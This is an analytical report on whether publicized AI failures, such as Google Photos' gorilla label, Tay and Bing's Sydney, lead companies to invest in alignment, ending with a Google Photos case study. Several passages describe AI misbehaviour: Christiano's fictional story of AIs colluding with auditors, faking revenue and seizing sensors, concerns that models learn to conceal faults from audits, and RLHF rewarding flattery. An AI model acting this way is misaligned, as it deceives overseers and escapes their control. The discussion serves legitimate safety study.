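# Public failures of image classifiers and language models, and their effect on companies' alignment work

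## What counts as a reputational failure and what counts as alignment work

A reputational failure is a publicly reported output or action of an AI system that damages the standing of the company behind it. In two examples from the 2010s, Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay praised Hitler. Some people argue that these failures do some good because they push companies to invest in alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its makers and users intend. Testing that argument requires careful definitions, because companies react to embarrassment in very different ways and researchers disagree about which reactions count as alignment work.

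Reputational failures are a subset of AI incidents, which are events, recorded in a public database, in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found 9,001 incidents in three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. An incident can hurt people without affecting the company. The harm in the gorilla case was representational, meaning that it demeaned a social group, whether or not anyone lost money or access to a service.

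### How a model produces an insult that nobody wrote

An image classifier is a model that assigns labels to pictures. Engineers start with a large collection of photographs that people have already labelled and a program containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each photograph, the program computes a probability for every possible label. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct label. After enough repetitions, the weights respond to edges, then to shapes, then to whole faces, although no engineer has written down what a person looks like. The program can then label photographs that were not in the collection.

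By default, no one specifies which errors are unforgivable. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label. If a classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.3, the error is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, whether the other 0.7 is on "statue" or on "gorilla". Cody Wild made the same point in *Some Mistakes are More Mistaken Than Others*, a talk about classifying websites. Mistaking a news site for a business site is trivial compared with mistaking a pornographic site for children's entertainment, but training on the standard measure only raises the probability of the right answer. Wild's remedy is a cost matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each possible confusion, though someone still has to think of the confusion in advance.

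The labels a classifier is given can also account for a good part of its errors. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) examined an OpenAI model that matches pictures to labels supplied by the user. The researchers gave it photographs of people and a list of labels that included "animal", "chimpanzee", "gorilla" and "orangutan", and it put 4.9% of the photographs into one of those four classes. The rate ranged from zero to 14.4% across racial groups and was highest for Black people. People under 20 were most likely to be put in the animal or crime-related classes, but adding "child" to the list drastically reduced those errors.

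*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that such errors fade as models improve in general. BLIP-2, a later model than CLIP, scored 94.9% to CLIP's 88% on a standard test of matching pictures with captions, but it also attached harmful labels to 44.5% of people with darker skin and 6.7% of people with lighter skin. A company can raise the confidence required to show a label, but then more photographs go unlabelled. Google's *AI Outside In* presents this as a choice somebody has to make between two kinds of error.

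Today's chatbots are based on language models, which are trained on text to predict and produce text. Engineers take an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's weights so that each actual next word becomes more probable given the words before it. The finished model continues whatever text a user supplies. The internet contains a lot of bigotry, so a bigoted answer is a likely continuation of a question phrased the way bigots phrase things. The model produces that answer word by word, and the resulting sentence may not appear anywhere in the training text.

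Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to move a language model away from imitating its training text. People compare or rate several answers to the same request. Engineers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate any new answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters mark slurs down, slurs become rarer. One weakness is that the method rewards what raters like, which may be flattery. Another is that raters don't judge answers to requests that nobody thought to try.

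Failures persist even in companies that have written down exactly what they want. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on its public rules for model behaviour, OpenAI concedes that training can accidentally teach unwanted behaviour and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail when the situation changes.

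### Four things a company may do afterwards

Suppose a travel company runs a booking chatbot called Pip. A customer asks where to stay in Lyon, and Pip advises against one district "because immigrants live there". The customer posts a screenshot, and newspapers report it.

The company can apologise and perhaps withdraw Pip for a week. This may be the decent thing to do, but it doesn't change the model, and if Pip comes back unchanged, it will give the same advice.

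The company can apply a patch, a narrow change that stops one visible failure and leaves its cause in place. In an afternoon, engineers set the software to refuse any exchange containing the word "immigrant", and nobody can reproduce the screenshot. But the next customer, who asks whether the district is "still French", gets the same prejudice in other words, and a customer with an honest question about immigration rules gets a refusal.

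A root-cause fix is a change to the data, training or design that removes the reason for the failure. Pip's engineers might trace the advice to old travel-forum posts in the training text. They would then remove the posts, have people from several countries rate answers about neighbourhoods, retrain the model, and test it on hundreds of rephrasings of the question for dozens of cities. This takes weeks or months and may make Pip worse at something else.

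A company can also fund research that applies to future systems. For example, a team might spend two years developing a method to detect when a person's group membership has swayed a model's advice, even when the wording is unobjectionable. If the method works, it will be useful to other companies as well.

A company can do all of these, and the categories overlap. Retraining a model with known methods is a repair, but the engineers may discover a technique worth publishing along the way. A fair test for alignment work is whether it would still be useful if the company scrapped Pip.

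### Whether work on bias and toxicity counts

By the definition above, retraining Pip is alignment work, since neither the company nor its customers wanted the advice. Plenty of researchers would hesitate. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that go by the name:

- Task reliability: the system competently does what its developers want.
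- Social judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen undesirable social trends. Bias from unrepresentative training data belongs here.
- Takeover avoidance: the system does not steer the world towards outcomes that people do not want. The worry is mainly about future systems more capable than humans.

Pip's answer is an ordinary defect if alignment means task reliability, and a central example of misalignment if it means social judiciousness. It is nearly irrelevant to someone concerned with takeover.

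Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a narrower definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They reserve "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system does not know that harm will follow, they call it a "mistake", and they leave mistakes out of their programme because ordinary testing should handle the severe ones. A wrong photo label is probably a mistake under this definition, but the case is not clear-cut, because they count even an "instinctive" bias learned in training as "knowingly" causing harm. They also acknowledge that other researchers use "alignment" for a wider set of concerns.

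Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks that work on the embarrassing failures of current systems carries over to more dangerous ones. He argues that making today's recommender systems or image generators go well would require tools that later researchers could reuse, along with laws and precedents that would slow the release of risky systems. He was replying to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who agrees that today's models are a useful testing ground but fears a backlash if the public comes to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive".

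The two kinds of work can also conflict. Jha and colleagues point out that reducing a model's factual errors helps people who worry about misinformation, but it also makes the model more capable, which people who worry about takeover may not want. Training a model until its written reasoning offends nobody may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to conceal it. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves everyone. That seems right, so each method has to be checked separately for how much it helps alignment. A list of banned words helps very little, while a way of finding out why a model gave an answer might help a lot.

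Researchers who study social bias also object to the vocabulary. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and that talk of misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers evade accountability. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and classed 2,182 as AI safety, of which only 8 mentioned race. This is partly because they gave each paper exactly one main class and defined "ethics" to include discrimination, but 8 is still very few for mentions of any kind. They also observe that most of the safety frameworks published by leading developers, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions, contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. An offensive output can therefore cause an uproar without triggering the framework that governs what the company treats as a safety problem.

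The division between safety and ethics extends to the researchers as well as the definitions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. There is some overlap, since 51% of the researchers with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. But a company that hires a fairness team after a scandal has probably not hired people who study deception in advanced models. This report therefore counts work on bias and toxicity separately from work on controlling more capable systems, and does not treat a failure that led to a better slur filter as having contributed to the latter.

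### The links between an embarrassment and lasting research

The claim that failures promote alignment depends on five steps: people outside the company notice the failure, it harms the company, managers blame the model's behaviour, they fund work on that behaviour, and the work is general and lasting enough to matter for later systems. Even if four in five of the failures that reached each step passed it, which is a generous estimate, only about a third would pass all five.

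Whether a failure is noticed depends heavily on outsiders. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator.

Even a large scandal may cost a company little. Company filings must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, yet half of the 1,901 incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed, before or after. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but of only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of information. An omission doesn't prove that an incident cost the company nothing, but it suggests that its managers and lawyers saw no serious threat to its finances.

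Managers may blame a public failure on a malicious user who provoked the output, in which case the natural response is to restrict users, or on the press office for handling the story badly. If they blame the model, that judgement affects alignment work only if they commit staff, money, computing power or research time to it. At least one large company has a route for this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals behind its rules for model behaviour. Embarrassment is therefore an official reason to change how a model behaves, though a rule about behaviour can lead to a patch as easily as to research.

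### The missing comparison

Suppose that Pip's owner employed 10 people on alignment before the screenshot and 25 a year later. The failure may not account for all 15 new jobs. To measure its effect, we would need to know how many people the company would have employed on alignment by then if Pip had never said anything offensive, and no history of the company contains that number.

When a company does more alignment work after a public failure, the increase probably has other causes too. A company that puts a chatbot in front of millions of people makes an embarrassment more likely and also needs more safety staff, so the launch could explain both. New laws, rivals' products and plans made long before the scandal can also lead to more alignment work. OpenAI lists four regular sources of changes to its behaviour rules: public issues and feedback, problems found inside the company, changes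 in other policies, and new capabilities or products. Several of these usually apply at once after a public failure. Writers also tend to retell the failures that produced a dramatic response and forget the others, which makes the effect of failures look larger than it is.

A comparison with a similar company that had no scandal would help. If a rival went from 10 alignment staff to 22 over the same year, the failure explains perhaps 3 of Pip's 15 new posts, assuming the two companies would otherwise have added the same number of staff. But the rival may also have hired people in response to Pip's failure, in which case 3 is too low. Internal documents from before and after the failure would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. Their public explanations are some evidence, though a company under attack has an interest in announcing a large response.

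Some of the four responses are easier to link to a particular failure than others. A quick, narrow change is easy to link. When Jacky Alciné complained publicly about Google's gorilla label, the company resolved the matter within 14 hours, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, and the connection is clear without comparing Google to another company. A research programme that starts two years after a scandal is harder to link, because many events could have prompted it.

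## Why a public failure might, or might not, raise alignment spending

We can't observe what a company would have done without a scandal, but we can work out how a profit-seeking company should respond to one. Some people expect companies to fix the causes of visible failures, because faulty products sell badly. Others expect companies to do whatever stops the complaints for the least money.

### Why failures might lead to real fixes

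AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) presents the optimistic view clearly. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and later became lead author of the Google DeepMind paper that separates misalignment from mistakes. He expected AI systems to improve gradually, so that they would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. He also expected researchers to learn from the small failures rather than just hide the symptom and release the system again. He gave the example of bias, where someone noticed that AI systems were unfair and soon there was "a ton of research into fairness". Shah thought companies were right to keep using the unfair systems in the meantime, because the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

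I don't think the example supports such a strong conclusion. A large literature on fairness shows that researchers responded, but it doesn't show that the companies with unfair systems paid for the work or used it.

Companies have some commercial reason to invest in safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the standard economics of product safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they will avoid an unsafe one or pay less for it. Its maker also loses reputation and may face lawsuits or new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should therefore see safety as in its own interest.

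A dispute about RLHF shows how far people take this argument. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) against people who thought it had sped up dangerous AI. He claimed that RLHF mattered little to profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix the obvious problems. Weeks later Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was openly hostile to some users. In the comments on Christiano's post, a critic called Sydney "economically unviable" and concluded that a company can't sell a chatbot without RLHF or something as good. Another commenter added that average scores on tame tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves when people try to provoke it, which is when a large company has most to lose.

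Sydney is weak evidence, because the critic was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. But if the critic was right, companies had a strong reason to pay for RLHF even without a scandal, since they needed it to have a product at all. The more alignment work helps sell a product, the less spending on it depends on public failures. Failures matter most for work that is somewhat useful to the business but that managers would otherwise put off.

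### Whether the skills carry over

Even a company that cares only about sales might learn something from repairing its products. This is the part of the optimistic case that Christiano believes. He thinks researchers will find it hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before they have put basic solutions into practice. More ambitious methods also use many of the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, and engineers still have to train them on expensive human judgements, as in RLHF. Building the simple version shows which of the complicated ideas are practical. Stephen Casper similarly claims that work on today's embarrassing failures produces reusable tools.

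However, Christiano, one of the best-known defenders of practical alignment work, rejects a main premise of the argument that scandals are good for alignment, namely that embarrassment pushes companies towards deep solutions. Some of his critics complained that RLHF hides symptoms that would otherwise have forced companies to find something better. He replied that this was far too optimistic about how people respond to superficial problems, and that without RLHF, companies would have used cruder tricks or adopted RLHF a little later.

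Other researchers doubt that the skills gained from fixing these failures will carry over well enough to more capable systems. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, engineers can fix a failure when a person can read the transcript and see what went wrong, because they can check each attempted fix the same way. They can't do this when the system is smarter than its overseer. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He described the field as still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman.

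Shah has moved some way towards this position. Rob Wiblin interviewed him again in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that the success of alignment methods on current systems was not much evidence about future systems. He still expected to see many of the problems in advance, and thought researchers could already practise on some of them, such as supervising work that is hard to check.

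On this view, the value of a public failure depends on the kind of failure. Anyone can recognise a racial slur, so getting rid of slurs gives a team little practice at catching errors that a person would miss. A failure in which a model persuaded an expert with a false account of its own work would teach the team more, but it would be much less interesting to newspapers.

### A simple model of the company's choice

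A small model shows when a company that cares only about money would pay for each response. Let *e* be the effort that the company puts into preventing a failure. It picks the *e* that minimises

c(e) + p(e) · v · L

Here *c* is the yearly cost of the effort, and *p* is the chance of a failure in a year. *v* is the chance that the public sees the failure and blames the company, and *L* is what the company loses if that happens.

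Suppose the owner of Pip, the travel chatbot that gave bigoted advice about a district of Lyon, has done nothing yet. The owner estimates that there is a 10% chance each year of another such failure, and that it would lose $100 million if one happened. Newspapers are watching, so *v* is 1. The owner can pay for a research programme that halves the chance of failure, a patch that cuts it to 2%, or both.

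| Choice | Yearly cost | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| Research programme | $20m | 5% | $5m | $25m |
| Patch | $1m | 2% | $2m | $3m |
| Patch and programme | $21m | 1% | $1m | $22m |

The programme saves $5 million and costs $20 million, so the owner doesn't buy it. The owner does buy the patch, which saves $8 million and costs $1 million. The patch makes the programme an even worse purchase, because the programme then removes only one percentage point of risk instead of five. Without the patch, the programme pays for itself once *L* exceeds $400 million, since 5% of $400 million is $20 million. With the patch, *L* has to exceed $2 billion.

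These figures are invented, but patches do seem to be cheap compared with retraining. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a product like Google's Gemini consists of a single set of weights that must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to command of many languages. A change that improves safety can make the model worse at meeting any of the others. Filters outside the model are much easier to adjust, and a company can apply them to particular requests.

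The model also suggests why a failure would change spending. If the company didn't buy the patch before the scandal, its managers may have underestimated the risk. Suppose they had put the chance of failure at 1%. They would then have expected a patch that removes four-fifths of the risk to save $800,000, which is less than it costs. After the failure, they raise their estimate to 10% and expect the same patch to save $8 million. If managers learn nothing new from a failure, it should not have this effect.

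Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their views on AI safety. Shah recalled that all but one named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. This is one person's memory of an internal survey, and it covers researchers, not the executives who set budgets. Still, if public failures were a major influence, more than one researcher should have named something else.

Two changes to the example strengthen the case for research. First, a method may last. If $20 million buys a method that works for ten years, it costs $2 million a year and beats doing nothing, though it still isn't worth buying on top of the patch. Second, a method may prevent many kinds of failure. Suppose Pip can embarrass its owner in 30 unrelated ways, each as likely and as costly as the first. Thirty patches cost $30 million a year and leave an expected loss of $60 million. A $20 million programme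 that halves all the remaining risks saves another $30 million, so the owner buys it. The owner also can't write a patch for a failure that nobody has imagined. A steady run of varied failures should therefore raise spending on alignment research more than one spectacular failure would, even if the single failure gets more attention.

### Failures that nobody sees or blames on the company

So far we have set *v* to 1, which assumes that the public always notices a failure and blames the company. That is reasonable when a screenshot of the failure makes the front page, but not for most other failures. If the public would notice and blame the company only one time in ten, the patch saves $800,000 on average, and even the patch isn't worth buying.

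Askell and colleagues give several reasons to expect a low *v* in AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect the aircraft's software. The victims are often not the customers. For example, when a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will offend again, the defendants suffer from its biases. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too spread out for anyone to assign to one company.

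*L* also has a limit, because a company can't lose more than it can pay. If a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $50 billion in damage, the expected damage is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million. Ordinary embarrassments never get near this limit. The dangers that many alignment researchers worry about most could exceed it, so the company has the least reason, relative to the damage, to prevent them.

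More awkwardly, under this formula the company gains as much from lowering *v* as from lowering *p*. Suppose Pip's owner can spend $1 million to keep journalists and outside testers away from Pip, cutting *v* from 1 to 0.2. This saves $8 million, the same as the patch, but Pip gives as much bigoted advice as before.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a piece of fiction in which people respond sensibly to each AI failure and still lose control. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money in a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People penalise the behaviour in training and add more sensors and audits. Over the years they build an enormous system whose real purpose is to ensure that no one ever reports trouble, and the machines eventually achieve this by taking control of the sensors. Christiano presented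 the story as somewhat unlikely, and fiction is not evidence about companies. But each repair in the story is more than a patch, and a reasonable company might make it.

A plan from Anthropic shows how hard it can be to distinguish fixing a root cause from only removing the warning signs. If audits of a model turn up such signs, the company's researchers would roughly identify the cause, rewind the training and try again until the model passes. Identifying the cause is necessary for a root-cause fix, but repeating the process until the signs disappear could also produce a model whose faults the audits happen to miss. That risk depends heavily on how many independent methods the auditors use, and the plan calls for many.

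In 2019, Shah's answer to the worry about appearances was that if a system withheld information from its users, someone would investigate why, and the deception would come out before it became dangerous. By 2025 he was putting more faith in outside specialists with access to a company's systems and time to study the details. Failing that, he favoured scorecards that rank companies on safety, hoping they would compete for first place. In the model, good auditors raise *v* for failures that the public would never notice by itself.

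Managers care about more than money. Askell and colleagues call the company that cares only about profit a worst case, and warn that treating companies this way may help make them like that. DeepMind had a team working on the safety of advanced AI well before Shah joined, and he pointed out that nobody had forced the company to pay for it. He still advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic". The people inside care, but they can make only a few safety improvements at a time, so someone who wants another has to explain exactly what to do and why it won't break anything else. A scandal might help by getting one improvement made sooner, though another would then have to wait.

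In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, the commentator mhdempsey argues that the safety movement's one commercial hope was that users, regulators and investors would reward careful companies, and that they didn't. This opinion is too sweeping, because customers may ignore a company's general reputation for safety and still abandon a chatbot that insults them.

### When delay costs more than the scandal

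Retraining a model takes time, and a rival may use that time to win customers. Suppose that Pip's owner releases one new version a year, that the research programme would delay it by three months, and that each month of delay costs $30 million in lost business. A patch that takes an afternoon causes no such delay, but the programme's total cost rises to $110 million. For the programme to pay for itself, *L* would have to exceed $2.2 billion without the patch, or $11 billion with it.

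Competition can make this worse over time. In the race that Askell and colleagues describe, the company that finishes first gains the most. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to catch up. They all end up in roughly their original places with riskier products, though all would have preferred an agreement to be careful. A scandal at one company might strengthen the incentive to rush if its rivals see a chance to take its customers. It would weaken that incentive if customers came to distrust all chatbots, because every company would then benefit from its rivals being careful.

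Askell and colleagues say this depends on a real advantage to being first, which may not exist. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes, and see more clearly what regulators will allow. Drug companies also have much to gain from speed, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety, most likely because a dangerous drug already exposes them to regulatory penalties, lawsuits and lost customers.

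Self-driving cars offer evidence on both sides. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that without enough regulation and clear industry standards, companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly. An October 2025 opinion piece in Semafor attributes Google's long delay in offering robotaxis on a large scale to its awareness of the risk. This fits the model, since a fatal crash is visible, is easy to blame on the car's maker, and can put the company out of business. But the same piece cites a 2017 RAND Corporation study, which found that releasing cars as soon as they drove a little better than people could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths over three decades, and that waiting for much better cars would save fewer lives.

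In 2019, Shah doubted that any company would race ahead with no thought for safety, because a company that destroys the world also destroys itself. That reasoning may hold for extinction, but it doesn't apply well to chatbots that insult people, because the company can gain from an early launch while strangers bear most of the harm. When he later described working at Google DeepMind, Shah gave more weight to speed. He said that launch schedules matter a great deal, and that requiring tests before release creates pressure to make the tests quick. Google does run some tests before every launch, including on whether a model will incite violence, and Shah said that bad enough results would stop a release.

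### Whether outside work replaces company work

If commercial pressure does make companies pay for alignment, charities and universities may be funding work that companies would have done anyway. This argument appeared in 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI system hacked another company.

A company keeps adding to its safety work until another dollar spent there brings in no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose it reaches that point at $30 million of safety work a year. If a charity then does $10 million of the same work and gives away the results, the company needs to spend only $20 million to keep the total at $30 million, and it can spend the other $10 million on capability. In the cost model, outside work *g* is added to the company's own spending *e* in the term p(e + g). The company chooses *e* to reach the same total as before,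 so each dollar of *g* removes a dollar of *e* until the company spends nothing on safety.

The second part concerns warning signs, which are visible failures that people take as evidence of a more serious danger to come. A warning sign makes companies, governments and the public more aware of risk. They put more effort into safety, so fewer warning signs appear, awareness fades, and the effort falls again. If so, an outsider who prevents a warning sign also prevents the effort it would have caused. In the view of people who think only a frightening incident could bring about an international treaty, safety work that prevents failures in today's models might even do slight harm, and some methods for controlling dangerous systems should wait until the systems are dangerous.

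I think the budget argument follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions are strong. It requires outside work to be a perfect substitute for company work, but outsiders often make alignment cheaper instead. If a university develops most of Pip's $20 million programme and the owner can install the result for $4 million, an owner with no patch will now buy it, because it saves $5 million. Company spending then rises from zero. An owner who already has the patch still won't buy it, because it would save only $1 million. The argument also requires a company to adjust its safety budget dollar by dollar. Shah's description of busy people who can manage a few changes at a time suggests otherwise, and such a company might well adopt a finished method that it would never have got round to developing.

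The argument that preventing public failures reduces companies' motivation to do alignment work assumes that such failures reliably lead to serious safety work, which is disputed. If a typical scandal leads only to a blocked word and an apology, preventing it gives up little safety work, so there is little reason to hold back. Even if public failures do lead to serious work, companies would respond only to failures people can see, and a model that had learned to appear harmless would prompt no response. Public failures also harm people, so anyone who leaves a known fault in place for its educational value needs to be very confident that companies will learn from it.

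Holding methods in reserve also looks risky because, as Christiano's argument about practice implies, engineers who have never used a method on a working product may get it wrong the first time. Christiano objected to the related idea that researchers should slow AI down by not making it more obedient. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

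Companies may also respond to better safety by taking more risk, as drivers with safer cars may drive faster. *Notes on risk compensation* models a company that balances the benefits of more capable AI against the chance of a disaster. In the simplest case, when outsiders double the amount of safety work, the company doubles the capability of what it releases and the chance of disaster stays the same. If the company greatly prefers a world without AI to a disaster, extra safety work can even make a disaster more likely, because the company would otherwise have released nothing. Aeroplanes show both this effect and its limit. Hardly anyone would have flown in machines as dangerous as the first prototypes, so early improvements led to more flights and more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying. The post describes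 a model with only this effect as unrealistic for any field.

### What each view predicts

Almost everyone expects a company to respond quickly to a publicized failure, so a quick response is poor evidence for any of these views. The views differ more about what happens in the following years.

If Shah's 2019 view was right, we would expect companies to trace failures to their causes and the same failure not to return in a later product or in slightly different words. Work that began after a scandal should also continue after press coverage fades. Shah named historical case studies as evidence that could change his mind.

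The cost model predicts that companies will make narrow fixes and keep them for years, because a working patch removes most of the reason to pay for anything better. Companies would respond to the amount of blame, not the amount of harm. They would do further research mainly when losses reach hundreds of millions of dollars or when many different failures occur together. If most scandals have little effect on share prices or sales, the model predicts little more than patches. When outsiders test products and publicly name the worst, the named companies would improve on the published test, and untested products would improve less. If the race argument is right about how expensive delay is, companies would also shorten their testing when a rival is about to launch.

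If the equilibrium argument is right, companies will spend more on safety after an incident, gradually spend less during quiet periods, and drop work that outsiders provide for free. Few companies publish figures detailed enough to check this.

If Christiano is right that researchers develop alignment methods for their own reasons and companies adopt them when a product needs them, the important methods should be older than the scandals that seem to have prompted them. RLHF is consistent with this, since Christiano's team published its first results in 2017, more than five years before Sydney.

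## Google's photo labels and search suggestions

Google is a good test of these predictions because two of its products gave insulting results in public, and outsiders checked years later what had changed. Google Photos labeled photos of people as gorillas. Autocomplete, which suggests endings for half-typed searches, offered bigoted ones. By 2013, researchers and campaigners had collected many of these suggestions.

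### The gorilla label and the first repairs

Google released Photos as a standalone app in May 2015. An image classifier sorted each user's pictures into folders labeled "dogs" or "birthday party", for example. A month later Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, opened a folder called "gorillas" and found more than 80 photographs of a Black friend, which he had taken at a concert the year before. According to Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, he might have let a single mistake go, but after finding so many he posted a screenshot on Twitter.

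Eighty errors at once are less surprising than they look, because pictures of one person on one evening share a face, lighting and background. A model that gets one of them wrong will probably get many of them wrong. An average error rate doesn't show this clustering. Even if only one photograph in a million is mislabeled, the errors may fall on a few people, dozens at a time, and those people are the most likely to complain.

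Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect for social products, answered in less than two hours and asked permission to look at Alciné's account. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reproduced the exchange, which gives a rough outline of the repair. The app first stopped making folders with the label. Searches could still turn up some of the photographs, and Zunger explained that the software had failed to recognise a face in these.

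Google's first repair therefore seems to have been a rule that withheld the label whenever the software found a face. Such a rule depends on the face detector, and face detectors of the time also had trouble with dark skin. Metz reports that in 2016 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, could not get one to track her face until she put on a white mask. If Google did use this rule, it was weakest for the people it was supposed to protect. Google soon removed the "gorilla" label altogether.

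Zunger also promised longer-term fixes, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. One was linguistic ("words to be careful about in photos of people"), and the other was better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The first is still a patch, though a wider one. The second could fix the root cause, if two former Google employees were right about what it was. They told reporters for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that the company's training images had included too few photographs of Black people, and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its launch. Their explanation is plausible, but they gave it eight years later and the newspaper did not name them.

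### What testers found in 2018 and 2023

Two and a half years after the complaint, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested Google Photos with about 40,000 images, many of animals. The app was good at finding pandas and poodles, and it could still find baboons, but it returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words.

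The New York Times ran a smaller test in May 2023, with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, monkeys or baboons. It still found lemurs, whose name is rarely used as an insult. Baboons had come up in 2018, so Google had probably widened the block since then.

The newspaper's reporters tested the same pictures on three competing products. Apple's app failed to find nearly all the same primates, though a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape because the word was printed on it. Amazon's app returned a range of primates for "gorilla". Microsoft's OneDrive could not find any animal, so its failure to find primates doesn't show whether Microsoft was blocking them.

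Apple's software was about as good as Google's at finding animals other than primates, so the reporters inferred that Apple had switched its primate labels off. Apple declined to comment. If the reporters were right, Google's failure changed both companies' products, and comparing the two would understate its effect. But Apple seems to have copied only Google's patch of removing the labels.

Google Lens, a later tool that searches the web with a photograph, named the likely breed of a dog but did not name a gorilla. Its "visual matches" for the gorilla were pictures of other gorillas, so the software could evidently recognise the animal well enough to find more of them, despite the block. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that both Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people and were holding back because of the risk to their reputations.

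It is unclear whether the block still exists at the end of 2026. The Museum of Failure reports in *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit text, that it was still in place "nearly a decade later", but describes no test. Google has also rebuilt the search since the 2023 test. In September 2024, Aspinall (2024) announced in *Improved search in Google Photos* that users could type full descriptions as well as keywords, and that nearly half a billion people searched their photos every month. Engineers built the block for fixed labels, so it may not have survived the change, but they could equally have copied it to the new search.

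Google Photos still seems to block some search words. In August 2026 a user complained that the app would not search their library for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", even with the new AI search turned off. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), the user could find the same pictures by typing "hemp". This is one person's report, and nobody was insulted, but the block has the same weaknesses as Pip's word filter.

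### Why blocking is attractive

Suppose Google Photos users store a billion photographs of Black people, and the classifier labels one in a million of them "gorilla". That would produce 1,000 insulting labels. If users also store a million photographs of real gorillas and the classifier finds 95% of them, about 99.9% of the photographs labeled "gorilla" would show gorillas. The label would be excellent by ordinary standards, but Google still couldn't use it because of the 1,000 insulting errors.

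A company could try to reduce the error rate further, but it would struggle to prove that it had succeeded. If a tester tries *n* photographs and sees no errors, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under one in a million therefore takes 3 million photographs without an error, and showing that it is under one in a billion takes 3 billion. These should be photographs of different people, because errors cluster on particular people, but there are fewer than 3 billion Black people alive.

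The block removes the problem in an afternoon. In this example, users lose 950,000 correct labels but avoid 1,000 insults, so the block is the better choice if one insult does more harm than 950 missing labels, as most people would probably say it does. Margaret Mitchell joined Google after the incident, co-founded its Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team. After leaving the company, she told The New York Times that people rarely need to label a gorilla and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm of getting it wrong. With billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will come to light. A Google spokesman gave the same reason for keeping the block.

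This is a convincing reason to block the label but a weaker reason to do nothing else, and Mitchell herself supported removing the label "at least for a while". A model trained on too few dark-skinned faces will still make other mistakes with them, and failing to detect a face on a security camera or in front of a car matters more than putting a photo in the wrong folder. Ordóñez asked how anyone could trust the software in other settings if companies did not solve the problem in this one.

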